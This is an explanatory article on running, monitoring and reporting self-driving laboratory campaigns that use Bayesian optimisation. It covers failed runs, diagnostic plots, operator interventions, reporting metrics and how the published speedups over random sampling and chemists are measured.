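Researchers can fit a model to part of the data and still keep the full record. When Snapp and Brown fitted a model to 13,250 results, it smoothed over the highest peaks and so underestimated the best structures. A model fitted to 4,060 results near the best predicted that region better, but one fitted to only 410 did worse. The excluded results still showed where the laboratory had already looked.

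### Failed runs

A failed run can add to the explored region if the failure provides information about the material. When the wrong crystal forms at 900 °C, the laboratory learns something about the feasible region there, though not what the objective value would have been. It learns nothing about the material from a run that failed because the detector lost its connection. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend recording synthesis failures separately from measurement failures and from runs that an operator cancelled, because a single label for missing data would hide these differences. Discarding synthesis failures may also lead the algorithm to propose similar conditions again.

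Suppose 12 of the 60 runs in the yield campaign fail, eight because a solid blocks the reactor and four because the chromatograph breaks down. The campaign has then attempted 60 combinations, but it has evidence about feasibility for only 56 and yields for only 48.

*Boundary Exploration for Bayesian Optimization With Unknown Physical Constraints* describes a method that uses failed experiments directly. A group of neural networks estimates where experiments will work, and the algorithm then searches near the boundary of that region. The method uses neural networks rather than a Gaussian process, which tends to make the boundary too smooth.

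In *La Agente Óptima*, the software drew a coverage plot with one axis for each of the campaign's seven settings and one line for each experiment. It coloured valid results by yield and drew failed attempts as grey dashed lines, so readers can see which combinations of settings the laboratory tried and which of them gave no valid yield.

Even a successful run's position in the search space can be uncertain. Wakabayashi and Otsuka note that a sample's surface temperature can differ greatly from the heater's set point, and that the difference can change as equipment ages. Two experiments at the same nominal temperature may therefore have explored different conditions.

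### Using the data afterwards

Adaptive data are good evidence that particular recipes work, once replicates have confirmed them, and they often describe the area around the best recipe in detail. They are weak evidence that something doesn't exist. Even 30 truly random experiments without a success show only, at 95% confidence, that successes fill less than about 9.5% of the search space. If a campaign of 300 experiments includes 30 random ones, this limit comes only from the random ones. The adaptive experiments may strengthen the evidence of absence near the places they sampled, but only under the model's assumptions.

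Reading trends from a campaign's data is also risky. If a campaign tests methanol 20 times, mostly after it has found a good temperature, and another solvent twice at the start, methanol will probably have the higher average yield even if the solvents are equally good. A fair comparison would run both solvents at several of the same temperatures and catalyst amounts. Wakabayashi and Otsuka similarly warn about using length scales to rank settings by importance, because length scales depend on the kernel, how the researchers represent the settings and where the data are in the search space.

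Some apparent trends come from how the search space was defined. Schilter and colleagues report that the best chloramine conditions used no catalyst, but they had excluded combinations of chloramine with the acid catalyst used in the NIS route. They had good chemical reasons for the exclusion, but the pattern is not a discovery because the campaign could not test whether that catalyst would help.

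Reusing the model elsewhere is harder still. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) notes that a self-driving laboratory's data depend on the policy that chose the experiments, so ordinary validation can overstate how widely a model applies. The usual check is to set aside some results at random and predict them from the rest. In an adaptive campaign, most of those results will be close to others near the optimum, where prediction is easiest. A test on new, randomly chosen conditions would be fairer, and the same experiments could also support a claim that something is absent from the search space. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* points out that a laboratory can stop random sampling at any time, whereas stopping an evenly spaced design early leaves the data unbalanced.

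Data from one task can also make a model perform worse on another. Wakabayashi and Otsuka describe a search for alloys that stay magnetic at high temperatures. Training the model first on data about magnetic moments sped up the early search, but training it first on spin polarisation alone made the search worse. They recommend comparing any reused model with one trained only on data from the current task.

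## How is a campaign checked while it runs and reported afterwards?

Operators check a running campaign by comparing the model's predictions with new results and by watching where the algorithm samples. They can then adjust the campaign without stopping the experiments. A published report should describe those adjustments as well as the best result, so that readers can tell how much the algorithm achieved by itself.

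Snapp and Brown wrote their operators' guide after a two-year search for printed plastic structures that absorb energy well when crushed. *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (Snapp, Verdier and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Five 3D printers made the structures, a robotic arm carried them to the testing equipment, and Bayesian optimisation chose new designs from 11 geometric settings and seven plastics. The laboratory tested about 50 structures on a typical day. Of its 25,387 tests, 13,250 gave valid data.

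The objective was energy-absorbing efficiency. This is the energy a structure absorbs before the stress exceeds a given limit, as a percentage of the most that any structure could absorb within that limit. The highest value known before the campaign was 71.8%, for balsa wood.

### Six settings for the whole campaign

Snapp and Brown list six settings that operators can change during a campaign. These govern the search as a whole, unlike experimental settings such as temperature. In the invented yield campaign, the changes might be:

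| Campaign setting | Possible change |
| --- | --- |
| Range of each experimental setting | Allow temperatures above 120 °C |
| Objective | Subtract a penalty for by-products |
| Surrogate model | Use a kernel that allows a rougher response |
| Acquisition function | Give uncertainty more weight |
| Search for the highest acquisition score | Score more candidate recipes |
| Data used to fit the surrogate | Use only results near the best recipe |

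Some changes affect only how the model represents the problem. An efficiency can't exceed 100%, but a Gaussian process may predict 104%. Snapp and Brown avoided this by modelling arctanh(2*y* − 1), where *y* is the efficiency as a fraction. Any prediction on the new scale converts back to an efficiency between 0 and 100%.

### Four plots to watch

**Response scatter plots** show every measured result against one experimental setting at a time, so the yield campaign would have three plots. Ideally, the best results are well inside the permitted range. If they are at a limit, the operator should consider widening the range, although an optimum at the edge can have other causes. These plots can't show how settings interact. If the best temperature is 80 °C with a lot of catalyst and 110 °C with a little, the temperature plot may show only a broad band of good yields.

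**The parity plot** compares the surrogate's prediction for each experiment with the measured result. If the surrogate predicts well, the points lie around the diagonal, where the two are equal, and scatter about as much as measurement noise would explain. If predictions and results are barely correlated, the surrogate can't identify good recipes, and the operator should change the acquisition function to favour exploration. If the predictions are mostly too high or mostly too low, the surrogate or the data used to fit it may need changing.

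This kind of plot revealed a problem with the model for the printed structures. The model was fitted to all the valid results and smoothed over the highest peaks, so its predictions levelled off at about 70%, even for structures that had measured higher. The algorithm therefore had little basis for choosing between the best designs. The overall correlation can hide this problem because most of the points are lower, so it helps to zoom in on the highest results.

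Snapp and Brown corrected the underprediction by fitting the model only to results near the best structure. When they kept just 410 results, the estimated noise became very small, a sign that they had removed too much data. During the campaign, the operators noticed the underprediction at test 17,730 and began choosing experiments with a model fitted only to nearby results. The best measured efficiency then rose from 70.6% to 75.2%.

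Snapp and Brown expect about 65% of the points on a parity plot to lie within one standard deviation of the noise from the diagonal, and they treat a much higher share as a sign of overfitting. This rule works better for thousands of results than for a short campaign, because the plot mostly shows predictions for experiments the model was fitted to. In the earlier temperature example, where the noise is 2 percentage points, a model fitted only to the reading of 63% at 90 °C would predict 62.8% there. That point would lie almost on the diagonal, although one reading gives very little information about the reaction.

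**The proximity plot** shows earlier results against their distance from the newest experiment. Suppose the newest run in the yield campaign is at 95 °C, 35 minutes and 2.5 mol%, and each setting is scaled from 0 to 1. Run 4, at 90 °C, 30 minutes and 3 mol%, is then 0.16 away, out of a maximum of √3 (about 1.73). A close neighbour means the algorithm is exploiting a known region, and a distant one means it is exploring.

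A short distance is a good sign late in a campaign but a concern in the first few rounds, when the operator may want an acquisition function that gives uncertainty more weight. If the plot measures distance in length scales, it can also reveal a poor surrogate. Experiments within about two length scales of the new one should give fairly similar results. If their results vary widely, the model is treating dissimilar recipes as similar, and the operator should reconsider the kernel.

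**The performance gamut** plots the objective against a second property. For example, a search for tough materials could plot toughness against stiffness to separate flexible materials from stiff ones that are equally tough. The operator adds the predicted results of the candidates that the algorithm scored for the latest experiment. These should form a dense cloud that extends beyond the best measured result. If the cloud is sparse, the algorithm may have missed the highest acquisition score and should score more candidates. Scoring more candidates takes more computing time, so Snapp and Brown suggest adjusting the number of candidates until choosing an experiment takes about as long as running one.

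The operator can also use the gamut to decide whether to change the objective. Suppose the second property in the yield campaign is the amount of a toxic by-product. If all the highest-yield recipes produce too much of it, a search for yield alone will keep finding unusable recipes.

### Pilot runs, restarts and fresh tests

Snapp and Brown's plots are for a campaign that is already running. Wakabayashi and Otsuka recommend a pilot run over representative regions of the search space before the full campaign. The pilot should test communication with the instruments, calculation of the objective, data logging, emergency procedures and what happens when an experiment fails.

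A campaign in *La Agente Óptima* looked for an ethanol and detergent mixture whose droplets would meet a surface at 65°. The search space allowed up to 60% ethanol, but with the stock solutions and well sizes available, the robot could make only about 50%. The program also recorded every failed run as an angle of 180°, the worst possible value. A trial run at 60% ethanol would have failed and exposed both mistakes before the search began.

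Restarting a search from different initial samples can show how much its result depends on luck. In one of the computational searches in *La Agente Óptima*, the first of five random starting molecules was already close to the best available. The rest of the search improved the objective only from 0.227 to 0.223 electronvolts, so the good final result is little evidence that the algorithm searched well.

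If one campaign has a 30% chance of settling on a lesser peak, the chance that three independent campaigns all do so is about 3%. The risk is probably higher in practice because campaigns with the same unsuitable kernel may fail in the same way. Three full campaigns also cost three times as much as one. A cheaper option is to replay the algorithm from many starting points on a table of past results, which *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* calls retrospective benchmarking. The table limits the search to recipes that someone has already tested, and each recipe's measurement noise is fixed, so a replay can't show how much new physical experiments would vary.

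A fair test needs results the model wasn't fitted to. Volk and Abolhasani (2024), in *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, recommend splitting the data into a training set and a test set. Testing on new random recipes would be fairer, but ten of them would use a sixth of the yield campaign's budget.

The laboratory can also save the prediction for each experiment before running it, which requires no extra experiments. The software in *La Agente Óptima* stores the model's prediction and uncertainty with every suggestion. However, the algorithm favours recipes with high predictions, so the saved predictions aren't a random sample and the optimizer's curse applies to them too. If the chosen recipes perform worse than predicted, the model may still be accurate for other recipes.

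The same test results can show whether the stated uncertainty is calibrated, meaning it matches the size of the errors. About 68% of new readings should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. This standard deviation has to include measurement noise. If the model's standard deviation is 3 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the combined value is √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. A small test can detect only severe miscalibration. With 20 new readings, a perfectly calibrated model would usually have between 10 and 17 within one standard deviation, so a count of 11 would be little evidence either way, but 6 would be a clear sign of overconfidence.

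Software can correct the stated uncertainty by widening or narrowing it. *Calibrated Regression Against An Adversary Without Regret* (2023) tested this in searches for the minimum of mathematical functions, with five runs on each function. On one function, the correction improved the average result from −0.38 to −1.03, close to the true minimum. On another, it improved the average from 9.9 to 8.3, but the difference was well within the statistical uncertainty. A physical campaign may have too few test results for a reliable correction. *On the role of Model Uncertainties in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) investigates this problem.

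### The cost of intervening

According to Snapp and colleagues, the large jumps in their best result usually came from luck or from human intervention. They highlight three interventions:

| Test number | Change | Best efficiency before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,829 | The algorithm received each structure's highest efficiency and the stress limit at which it occurred, instead of its efficiency at one fixed limit | 45% to 55% |
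| 15,678 | The printer cooled plastic parts before removing them, because removal had been deforming them | 60% to 68% |
| 17,730 | The model that chose experiments used only results near the best structure | 70.6% to 75.2% |

The changes probably helped, but without a parallel campaign that ran without them, we can't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. The changes also make the best-so-far curve harder to interpret. The first 4,828 tests used a different objective, so slow progress in that period is a poor measure of how well the algorithm could search under the later one. After the second change, the same plastic design could give a better result because the equipment no longer bent it.

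In the contact-angle campaign, the program still recorded failed measurements as 180° after the first intervention. The impossible mixture with 60% ethanol had already entered the data this way, and the next eight suggestions all stayed below 20% ethanol. With the operator's approval, the software lowered the ethanol limit to 50% and transferred 13 valid results to a new campaign. Two measurements then failed at 30–36% ethanol, close to the best mixtures found so far, because a backlight had moved slightly. The program recorded these as 180° too, which steered the search away from a promising region. A third campaign started from the 18 valid results and treated failed measurements as missing.

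The published plot marks these stages and the failed runs. It shows the best angle improving from 71.4° to 68.1° over 27 runs, then 67.8° for one further mixture that the language-model agent chose directly. The text mentions another five measurements, made for testing and preliminary checks, that the plot leaves out. The number of experiments could therefore be 27, 28 or 33, depending on which are counted.

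A change of objective causes a similar difficulty. The flow-chemistry campaign in the same paper first ran 20 valid experiments aimed at combining a high yield with low use of reagents and light, and its best yield was 48.5%. The operator then asked for yield alone, and the best yield rose to 58.8% within three more experiments. Reporting that the algorithm needed 23 experiments to optimise yield would understate its efficiency, because the first 20 had a different goal, but reporting that it needed only three would ignore the data from the earlier experiments.

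Readers can make such distinctions only if the laboratory keeps a log. The entry for an intervention should include the old and new settings, the reason for the change and which earlier results the campaign kept. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose recording every proposal, safety decision, command and instrument response as a separate event, with a timestamp and a link to the event that caused it. Readers could then tell a bad proposal from one that a safety check blocked or a device failed to carry out. The log would also record differences between the instruments' clocks, because messages can arrive out of order. Zhang and colleagues have built an initial version of the control software but have not yet tested the complete system.

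### Seven metrics for the published report

Volk and Abolhasani want papers on self-driving laboratories to report seven metrics:

| Metric | What to report |
| --- | --- |
| Degree of autonomy | Which steps in the loop need a person |
| Operational lifetime | How long the system can run with and without help |
| Throughput | How many experiments it performs per hour or day |
| Experimental precision | How much replicates vary, with random experiments run between them |
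| Material usage | How much each experiment uses in total, and how much of that is hazardous or valuable |
| Accessible parameter space | The limits of every setting and the available measurements |
| Optimisation efficiency | How the algorithm compares with random sampling or another method |

They ask for both demonstrated and theoretical values for lifetime and throughput, because the two can be very different. One of their systems could make more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but it made only about 100 with the longer reactions they studied. It could run for a month if someone supplied a fresh chemical every two days, so its unassisted lifetime was two days.

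In North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, Abolhasani says optimisation efficiency is the hardest of the seven to define. One way to express it is the acceleration factor, which compares the number of experiments two methods need to reach the same result.

Reporting was poor in the 17 studies that Volk and Abolhasani examined. Eleven didn't compare their algorithm with any other method, 12 gave no data on precision, and none gave quantitative information on the accessible parameter space. The 2025 survey in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* found that 40% of 111 studies reported some form of benchmarking. This is close to the earlier sample's 35%, and the two surveys chose their studies differently, so the increase isn't evidence of progress. No later survey appears to have counted all seven metrics, though individual papers report several of them. Snapp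 and colleagues, for instance, give the daily number of tests, the share of time the system was running, the dimensions of the search space and the variation among 15 copies of a design.

Even a paper that reported all seven could leave out the stopping rule, the treatment of failed runs and any changes made along the way. The accessible parameter space also doesn't show how large a region the campaign explored. Volk and Abolhasani suspect that many published campaigns missed the global optimum, because campaigns with more settings did not clearly need more trials to reach their reported optimum. This is weak evidence, since there were few studies and some settings may have had no effect.

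Wakabayashi and Otsuka's reporting list fills most of these gaps. It includes the initial experiments, the stopping rule, the kernel and noise model, the random seeds, failures, manual interventions and the availability of raw data. They also ask for both elapsed time and the number of experiments, since reducing one does not always reduce the other. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends a similar checklist of constraints, noise, budgets, seeds and released logs. Neither list covers how much of the search space the campaign explored.

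### What a reader needs

To judge a claim of convergence, a reader needs:

- what settled: the best-so-far curve, the proposals or the model's predictions
- the stopping rule, and whether the researchers chose it before seeing the results
- every result in order, with failures and interventions marked
- fresh replicates of the best recipe
- the results of any restarts, including those that ended somewhere else

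To judge a claim of coverage, a reader needs:

- the limits and step size of each setting, and any combinations excluded in advance
- the number of experiments attempted and the number that gave valid results
- which experiments were random and which the algorithm chose
- the measure of coverage, including how far each result is supposed to apply
- the model's errors on new recipes from across the search space

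The wording of a claim should then match this evidence. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes stating each supported claim together with a stronger one that the evidence doesn't support. A self-driving laboratory might report that it optimised a material under specified test conditions, and add that this doesn't establish a general mechanism or a material ready for use. Li's proposal is conceptual, but the same pairing works for ordinary claims about a campaign:

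| Evidence | Supported wording | Unsupported wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 96 runs, with a highest reading of 88% | "The best of 96 runs within these limits measured 88%" | "The optimum is 88%" |
| Four fresh replicates that average 86% | "The recipe averaged 86% in four repeats" | "The recipe yields 88%" |
| No new record in the last 20 runs, all near the best recipe | "Twenty more runs nearby brought no improvement" | "The search has converged on the best recipe" |
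| 30 random recipes, none of which measured above 90% | "Recipes that measure above 90% probably fill less than a tenth of the search space" | "No recipe can exceed 90%" |

In their abstract, Snapp and colleagues report a structure with an efficiency of 75.2%, their highest single reading. Repeats of that design averaged 73.1 ± 0.9%, and another design, tested 15 times, averaged 73.3 ± 0.9%. Both averages are above balsa's 71.8%, which supports the claim to have beaten the previous record, but an engineer should expect about 73%.

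The abstract of *La Agente Óptima* overstates a negative result from the contact-angle campaign when it says the agent "correctly inferred" that 65° was probably unattainable with the available reagents. The lowest reading, 67.8°, came from the highest ethanol concentration the robot could make, a limit set by the stock solutions and the size of the wells. A stronger ethanol stock might have lowered the angle further without any new reagent.

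## How much faster is a closed loop than other ways of searching?

In published comparisons, a closed loop typically reaches a given result in about a sixth of the experiments that another method needs. The reduction ranges from almost none to a hundredfold, and much of that variation comes from how researchers made the comparison.

### Two ways to measure the gain

Every comparison needs a second campaign, real or simulated, in which a reference strategy such as random sampling chooses the experiments. The acceleration factor compares how many experiments the two campaigns need to reach the same result:

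*AF = n_reference / n_algorithm*

The enhancement factor compares their best results after the same number of experiments, *n*:

*EF(n) = best_algorithm(n) / best_reference(n)*

Suppose random sampling first reaches a score of 80 at run 120, and the optimiser first reaches it at run 20. The acceleration factor is 120/20 = 6. If random sampling's best score after 20 runs is 64, the enhancement factor at run 20 is 80/64 = 1.25.

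Adding 100 to every score lowers the enhancement factor to 180/164, or about 1.10, although the experiments in both campaigns are unchanged. The acceleration factor is still 6. A change of units can also alter the enhancement factor, because 20 °C is twice 10 °C but only 3.5% more in kelvin. Enhancement factors for different objectives are therefore hard to compare.

The acceleration factor has a different weakness in that it depends on the target. If a share *p* of the search space meets the target, random sampling has an even chance of reaching it after about 0.69/*p* runs. Needing 120 runs therefore means that about 0.6% of the settings score 80 or more. With a harder target that only 0.3% of settings meet, random sampling would need about 240 runs, while a good optimiser already close to the peak might need only a few extra runs. Researchers who choose the target after seeing the results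 can make the factor larger by choosing a harder one.

Neither factor measures time. Random experiments don't depend on one another's results, so a laboratory can run them in parallel. If each experiment takes a day and the equipment holds 96, random sampling finishes its 120 runs in two days. An optimiser that chooses one experiment at a time needs 20 days for its 20 runs, despite an acceleration factor of 6.

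### The published figures

Fewer than half of the studies surveyed in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, the 2025 review by Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, included any such comparison. The review lists 33 acceleration factors, from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Its categories give quite different medians:

| Type of comparison | Number of factors | Median | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical: both campaigns ran new experiments | 7 | 18 | 2.5 to 56 |
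| Retrospective: the algorithm searched existing data | 19 | 5 | 1.3 to 100 |
| Computational: a simulation supplied the results | 7 | 7.4 | 1.3 to 25 |

The review concludes that self-driving laboratories are on average six times faster than random sampling, but only 19 of the 33 speedup factors use random sampling as the reference, and their median is 5. The other 14 use an evenly spaced design, a person or another algorithm as the reference. One of these, a factor of 1.3, tests random sampling against a person.

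The review also reports that acceleration tends to increase with the number of settings, which it calls a "blessing of dimensionality". This is plausible because good regions can become very rare in a large space. But the median of the listed acceleration factors doesn't rise steadily. It is 2.5 for searches with up to three settings, 10 for those with four and 7.4 for those with five or more.

Published enhancement factors vary even more, partly because researchers use the term for two quantities. When they compare the best property values, as in the formula above, the factors in the review's plot are between 1 and 2. When they compare how many good candidates each method found, the factor can be as high as 23. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) is a more recent example of the first kind. Its two best strategies,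 which used information about crystal phases, were expected to find values 1.8 and 2 times as large as random sampling would after 100 iterations.

The enhancement factor usually rises, peaks at 10 to 20 experiments per setting and then declines. For the invented yield campaign, with three settings, the peak would come after 30 to 60 runs. The peak is useful for planning but is a poor stopping rule, because the factor can fall while the optimiser is still improving, as the results of random sampling catch up.

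### Contrast, steepness and noise

To find out why the factors vary so much, Adesiji and colleagues simulated searches for a single peak in a space with two settings, running 100 campaigns for each method. They first varied the contrast, which is the highest value in the search space divided by the median. Contrast limits the enhancement factor because the algorithm can't do better than the highest value, while a single random experiment has a 50% chance of reaching the median. If the best possible yield is 91% and the median is 70%, the enhancement factor can't exceed 1.3 in a typical comparison. With a median of 30%, the limit would be about 3.

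In the simulations, higher contrast raised the peak enhancement factor but hardly changed the acceleration factor or the number of experiments needed to reach the peak. So if one laboratory reports an enhancement factor of 1.2 and another reports 2, the difference may come from their materials rather than the quality of their algorithms.

Next, the researchers varied the steepness of the response, measured as its largest slope when every setting is scaled to run from 0 to 1. The number of experiments needed to reach peak enhancement rose linearly with steepness. Peak enhancement was also higher for steeper responses, so an algorithm gained most over random sampling on the harder problems. Narrowing the search space around a peak in the response makes the response less steep on this scale, which helps explain why algorithms that narrow their search can converge quickly.

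Measurement noise affected acceleration more than it affected enhancement. Each simulated response had only one peak, so the simulations couldn't show how often an algorithm settles on a lower peak instead of the highest.

### Physical, replayed and simulated comparisons

A physical comparison is the most realistic because both campaigns are subject to new noise, failures and drift, but the laboratory has to spend part of its budget on a method it expects to perform worse. In one of the review's examples, Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing perovskite films within 85 processing conditions as Latin hypercube sampling, a design that spreads experiments evenly over each setting's range. In another, gold nanoparticles had to meet four requirements, and random sampling sometimes met three of them but never the fourth within 30 runs. When the reference method never reaches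 the target, the experiments can give only a lower limit on the acceleration.

Search methods can also be compared by replaying past results, which requires no new experiments. One team used measurements of 2,121 catalysts to simulate searches and found that the best algorithm needed up to 20 times fewer experiments than random sampling. The measured speedup also depends on choices in the analysis, such as the surrogate model. On one dataset of printed structures, three surrogate models gave acceleration factors of 2, 4 and 8.

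A simulation can run a reference campaign too large for any laboratory to carry out. The highest factor in the review, 100, comes from the palladium-film laboratory described earlier. The researchers built a model from their experimental data and searched it by computer. The algorithm took 100 steps to reach a hypervolume that random sampling reached after 10,000. The laboratory's four physical campaigns totalled 253 experiments, so the hundredfold figure describes a search of the model. The figure also rests on the assumption that someone would otherwise have made 10,000 random films.

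### What the reference should be

Random sampling is the most common baseline. Its expected progress depends only on how results are distributed across the search space. But chemists rarely choose experiments at random, so an algorithm that beats random sampling may not improve on a laboratory's normal practice.

A grid or Latin hypercube covers the space evenly but can waste experiments on flat regions and miss sharp peaks. A search for tough printed structures used a grid of 600 designs, each tested three times, as its reference. The review lists an acceleration factor of 18 for this study when the grid's best result sets the threshold, and 56 when the threshold is the best result that Bayesian optimisation found within a time budget.

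It can also be unclear which experiments belong to which method. In a campaign on light-emitting quantum dots with nine settings, 150 Latin hypercube experiments reached a best quantum yield of 151%. (Values above 100% are possible because one absorbed photon can lead to two emitted ones.) Bayesian optimisation then reached 158% in four more experiments, and the review lists an acceleration factor of 37.5 (150 divided by 4). But the algorithm was also trained on the first 150 experiments. If these are counted, the closed loop used 154 experiments, and nobody knows how many more Latin hypercube experiments would have been needed to reach 158%.

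Comparing a new algorithm with a good existing one avoids relying on random sampling, which is a weak reference. Researchers can still calculate the new algorithm's speedup over random sampling, because acceleration factors multiply if the target is the same. If one algorithm is five times as fast as random sampling and a second is twice as fast as the first, the second is ten times as fast as random sampling.

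Many laboratories care most about how a closed loop compares with the people who would otherwise choose the experiments. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, people needed 13 or 14 trials and Bayesian optimisation needed ten. There was little room for improvement because the search had only one setting to adjust.

### Fifty chemists against an optimiser

Shields, Stevens and colleagues (2021) reported a larger contest in *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis*. They took a palladium-catalysed reaction from the synthesis of a drug candidate and tested all 1,728 combinations of their chosen bases, ligands, solvents, concentrations and temperatures in the laboratory. They then built an online game in which players picked a combination and saw its measured yield.

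The 50 players were chemists and engineers from the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb and four universities, ranging from graduate students to faculty. Each could run up to 20 batches of five reactions, using only their own knowledge and the results so far. Bayesian optimisation played 50 games under the same limits, starting each with five random reactions.

People's first batches found yields about 15% higher than the algorithm's random ones, and a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0035). The algorithm's average was ahead by the fifteenth experiment, but its lead became statistically significant only after the fifth batch, or 25 experiments.

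The algorithm was also more consistent, reaching a yield above 99% in every game, while 28 of the 50 people came within 1% of the maximum. All three of the best recipes used an unconventional ligand, and Shields and colleagues suggest that people may have favoured ligands familiar from related reactions.

But most players stopped before their 100 experiments ran out, often because they thought they had found the best conditions, so Shields and colleagues calculated lower and upper limits on how well they could have done. The algorithm was significantly better if nobody who stopped early would have improved, but there was no significant difference if all of them would have reached 100% yield in their next batch. Neither assumption is realistic, so the algorithm probably owed part of its advantage to continuing after players had stopped. Stopping at 95% may still be sensible, since the reactions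 saved might be worth more than the last few points of yield.

In Nature's *Peer Review File* (2021), one referee further objected that without replicates, a yield of 99% can't be distinguished from 100%. This also weakens the later statement in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* that none of the experts found the global optimum. The referee considered 1,728 combinations too few to represent real problems, and wanted people and the algorithm to start from the same reactions.

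In a second set of simulations, Shields and colleagues started the algorithm from the players' first batches, which were better than its own. This gave it an early advantage but made little difference later.

The algorithm began each game with no results for this reaction, but the researchers had already tuned its model on six other palladium-catalysed reactions, and the contest didn't count that preparation. The chemists had years of experience, so neither side started from nothing. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared optimiser can match or beat chemists within a fixed list of options, but the contest didn't test who would draw up a better list.

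### Luck, selection and set-up work

A comparison between one optimised campaign and one reference campaign can be very misleading. Suppose both methods are random sampling and the target is rare. The chance that the first method appears at least *a* times as fast as the second is about 1/(1 + *a*), so one comparison in seven would give an acceleration factor of 6 or more. If researchers published only the comparisons in which the first method won, the median published factor would be 3, even though the two methods are equally fast on average.

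Most of the review's 33 factors come from replays or simulations, which researchers can repeat many times to average out this kind of luck. Luck can distort the seven factors from physical experiments more, because repeating a pair of campaigns means running all the experiments again.

None of the 33 factors is below 1. This may be because the algorithms help, but selective publication would have the same effect. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) describes such selection as a less-studied cause of inflated results in research that uses machine learning.

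Weak references are common in a neighbouring field, the use of machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning with that of a standard method. Machine learning was reported to be faster in 76 of them, but 60 of those 76 (79%) used a weak reference. Some compared a fast, rough method with a slow, precise one, and others used an inefficient standard method. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger references, the standard method did better in seven. Nobody appears to have done an equivalent audit for self-driving laboratories, so the 79% can't be applied to them, but random sampling is an easy reference to beat.

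Acceleration factors also tend to leave out the work of building the system and finding sensible limits for the settings. Suppose the optimiser in the first example needed 60 trial runs before its campaign could start, and random sampling by hand needed none. The acceleration factor would fall from 6 to 120/(20 + 60) = 1.5. If the laboratory ran ten similar campaigns after the same 60 trial runs, the factor would be 1,200/(200 + 60), or about 4.6. A closed loop is therefore easier to justify for a laboratory with a long series of related problems than for one with a single reaction to improve.

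### When Bayesian optimisation solved 9% of the problems

All the comparisons so far favour Bayesian optimisation over simpler methods, but other adaptive methods might do better. *Data-driven optimization* (Sahinidis, 2026) reports a test of 42 solvers on 502 mathematical problems with one to 300 variables. Bayesian optimisation solved only about 9% of them within 2,500 evaluations, while a new method, branch-and-model (BAM), solved 81%.

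Sahinidis argues that Bayesian optimisation struggles with the conditions that matter most in real materials campaigns: small budgets, dozens of settings, choices between discrete options, physical constraints and noise. The test suite covers few of these. According to The Optimization Firm's *black box optimization test problems*, all 502 problems have continuous variables and no noise, and the only constraints are limits on individual variables. The budget of 2,500 evaluations is about 40 times that of the invented yield campaign, so the method that wins in the tests may not be ahead after 60 evaluations.

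There is also a conflict of interest. Sahinidis wrote the *BAM User Manual* (2026) for The Optimization Firm, which distributes BAM and says it routinely uses these problems to develop the solver. BAM may therefore suit this suite better than it would suit new problems. But that doesn't explain why Bayesian optimisation did so badly, since several other established solvers also performed strongly. The result is a good reason to doubt Bayesian optimisation as the default for large, noise-free problems, but it is much weaker evidence about a reaction with five settings.

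Xie, Wan and Chen (2026), in *RECOB*, tested ten methods on problems closer to laboratory work. They trained models on data from physical experiments, including the mobile robot's search for photocatalysts, and let each method search the models. There were 14 tasks, with 20 trials per task. In each trial, every method began with the same ten experiments and then chose 100 more, one at a time. The score is the remaining gap to the best value that any method found, as a share of the range between the best and worst values:

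| Method | Average remaining gap |
| --- | --- |
| HEBO, a Bayesian optimisation package | 0.062 |
| Gaussian process with expected improvement (BoTorch software) | 0.071 |
| CMA-ES, an evolutionary method | 0.084 |
| Gaussian process with upper confidence bound (BoTorch software) | 0.115 |
| Gryffin, a Bayesian optimiser designed for categorical settings | 0.178 |
| Random sampling | 0.200 |

The best Bayesian methods left a gap about a third as large as random sampling did. But CMA-ES, which isn't Bayesian, was close behind them, and Gryffin, which is, was hardly better than random sampling. "Bayesian optimisation" covers methods of very different quality, so a result for one implementation may not hold for another. BAM was not among the ten methods, so the two studies don't show whether it would outperform them on laboratory problems.

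The exact ranking also depended on how the researchers ran the test. Xie, Wan and Chen retrained six of the models from different random starting points, and the order of the methods hardly changed. But when they replaced the models with tables of measured results, matching each proposal to the nearest unused experiment, HEBO ranked sixth after 60 evaluations, down from the leading group. This was probably because HEBO searches narrow regions closely and the tables had few experiments there. Random sampling, Sobol sampling and Gryffin were the bottom three in both versions.

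These tasks may still favour methods that rely on a model. Xie, Wan and Chen excluded datasets whose results their own models couldn't predict well enough, which probably removed some of the most irregular responses. They also left out measurement noise.

### Measuring cost and information

Counting experiments gives cheap and expensive ones the same weight. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* recommends reporting the cost or time needed to reach a target and the best result achieved within a fixed budget. By these measures, a laboratory that runs 120 cheap experiments at once could count as faster than one that runs 20 expensive ones in sequence.

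*Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes measuring how much a campaign learns for what it spends:

*RoE = ΔI / C*

Here *ΔI* is the information gained and *C* is the cost, which can include time, reagents, money, environmental impact and computing. One way to measure information gained is the drop in the model's variance, averaged over the search space. Suppose the average variance of the predicted yield is 64 squared percentage points, and a $50 experiment would lower it to 60 while a $200 experiment would lower it to 52. The first lowers the variance by 0.08 per dollar and the second by 0.06, so the cheaper experiment gains more information per dollar, although it gains less in total.

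This measure gives credit to an experiment that finds a low yield but shows where the reaction stops working, while the best-so-far curve would record no progress. But a campaign could score well by mapping poor regions thoroughly without ever finding a useful recipe, so the proposal adds the measure to the usual ones rather than replacing them.

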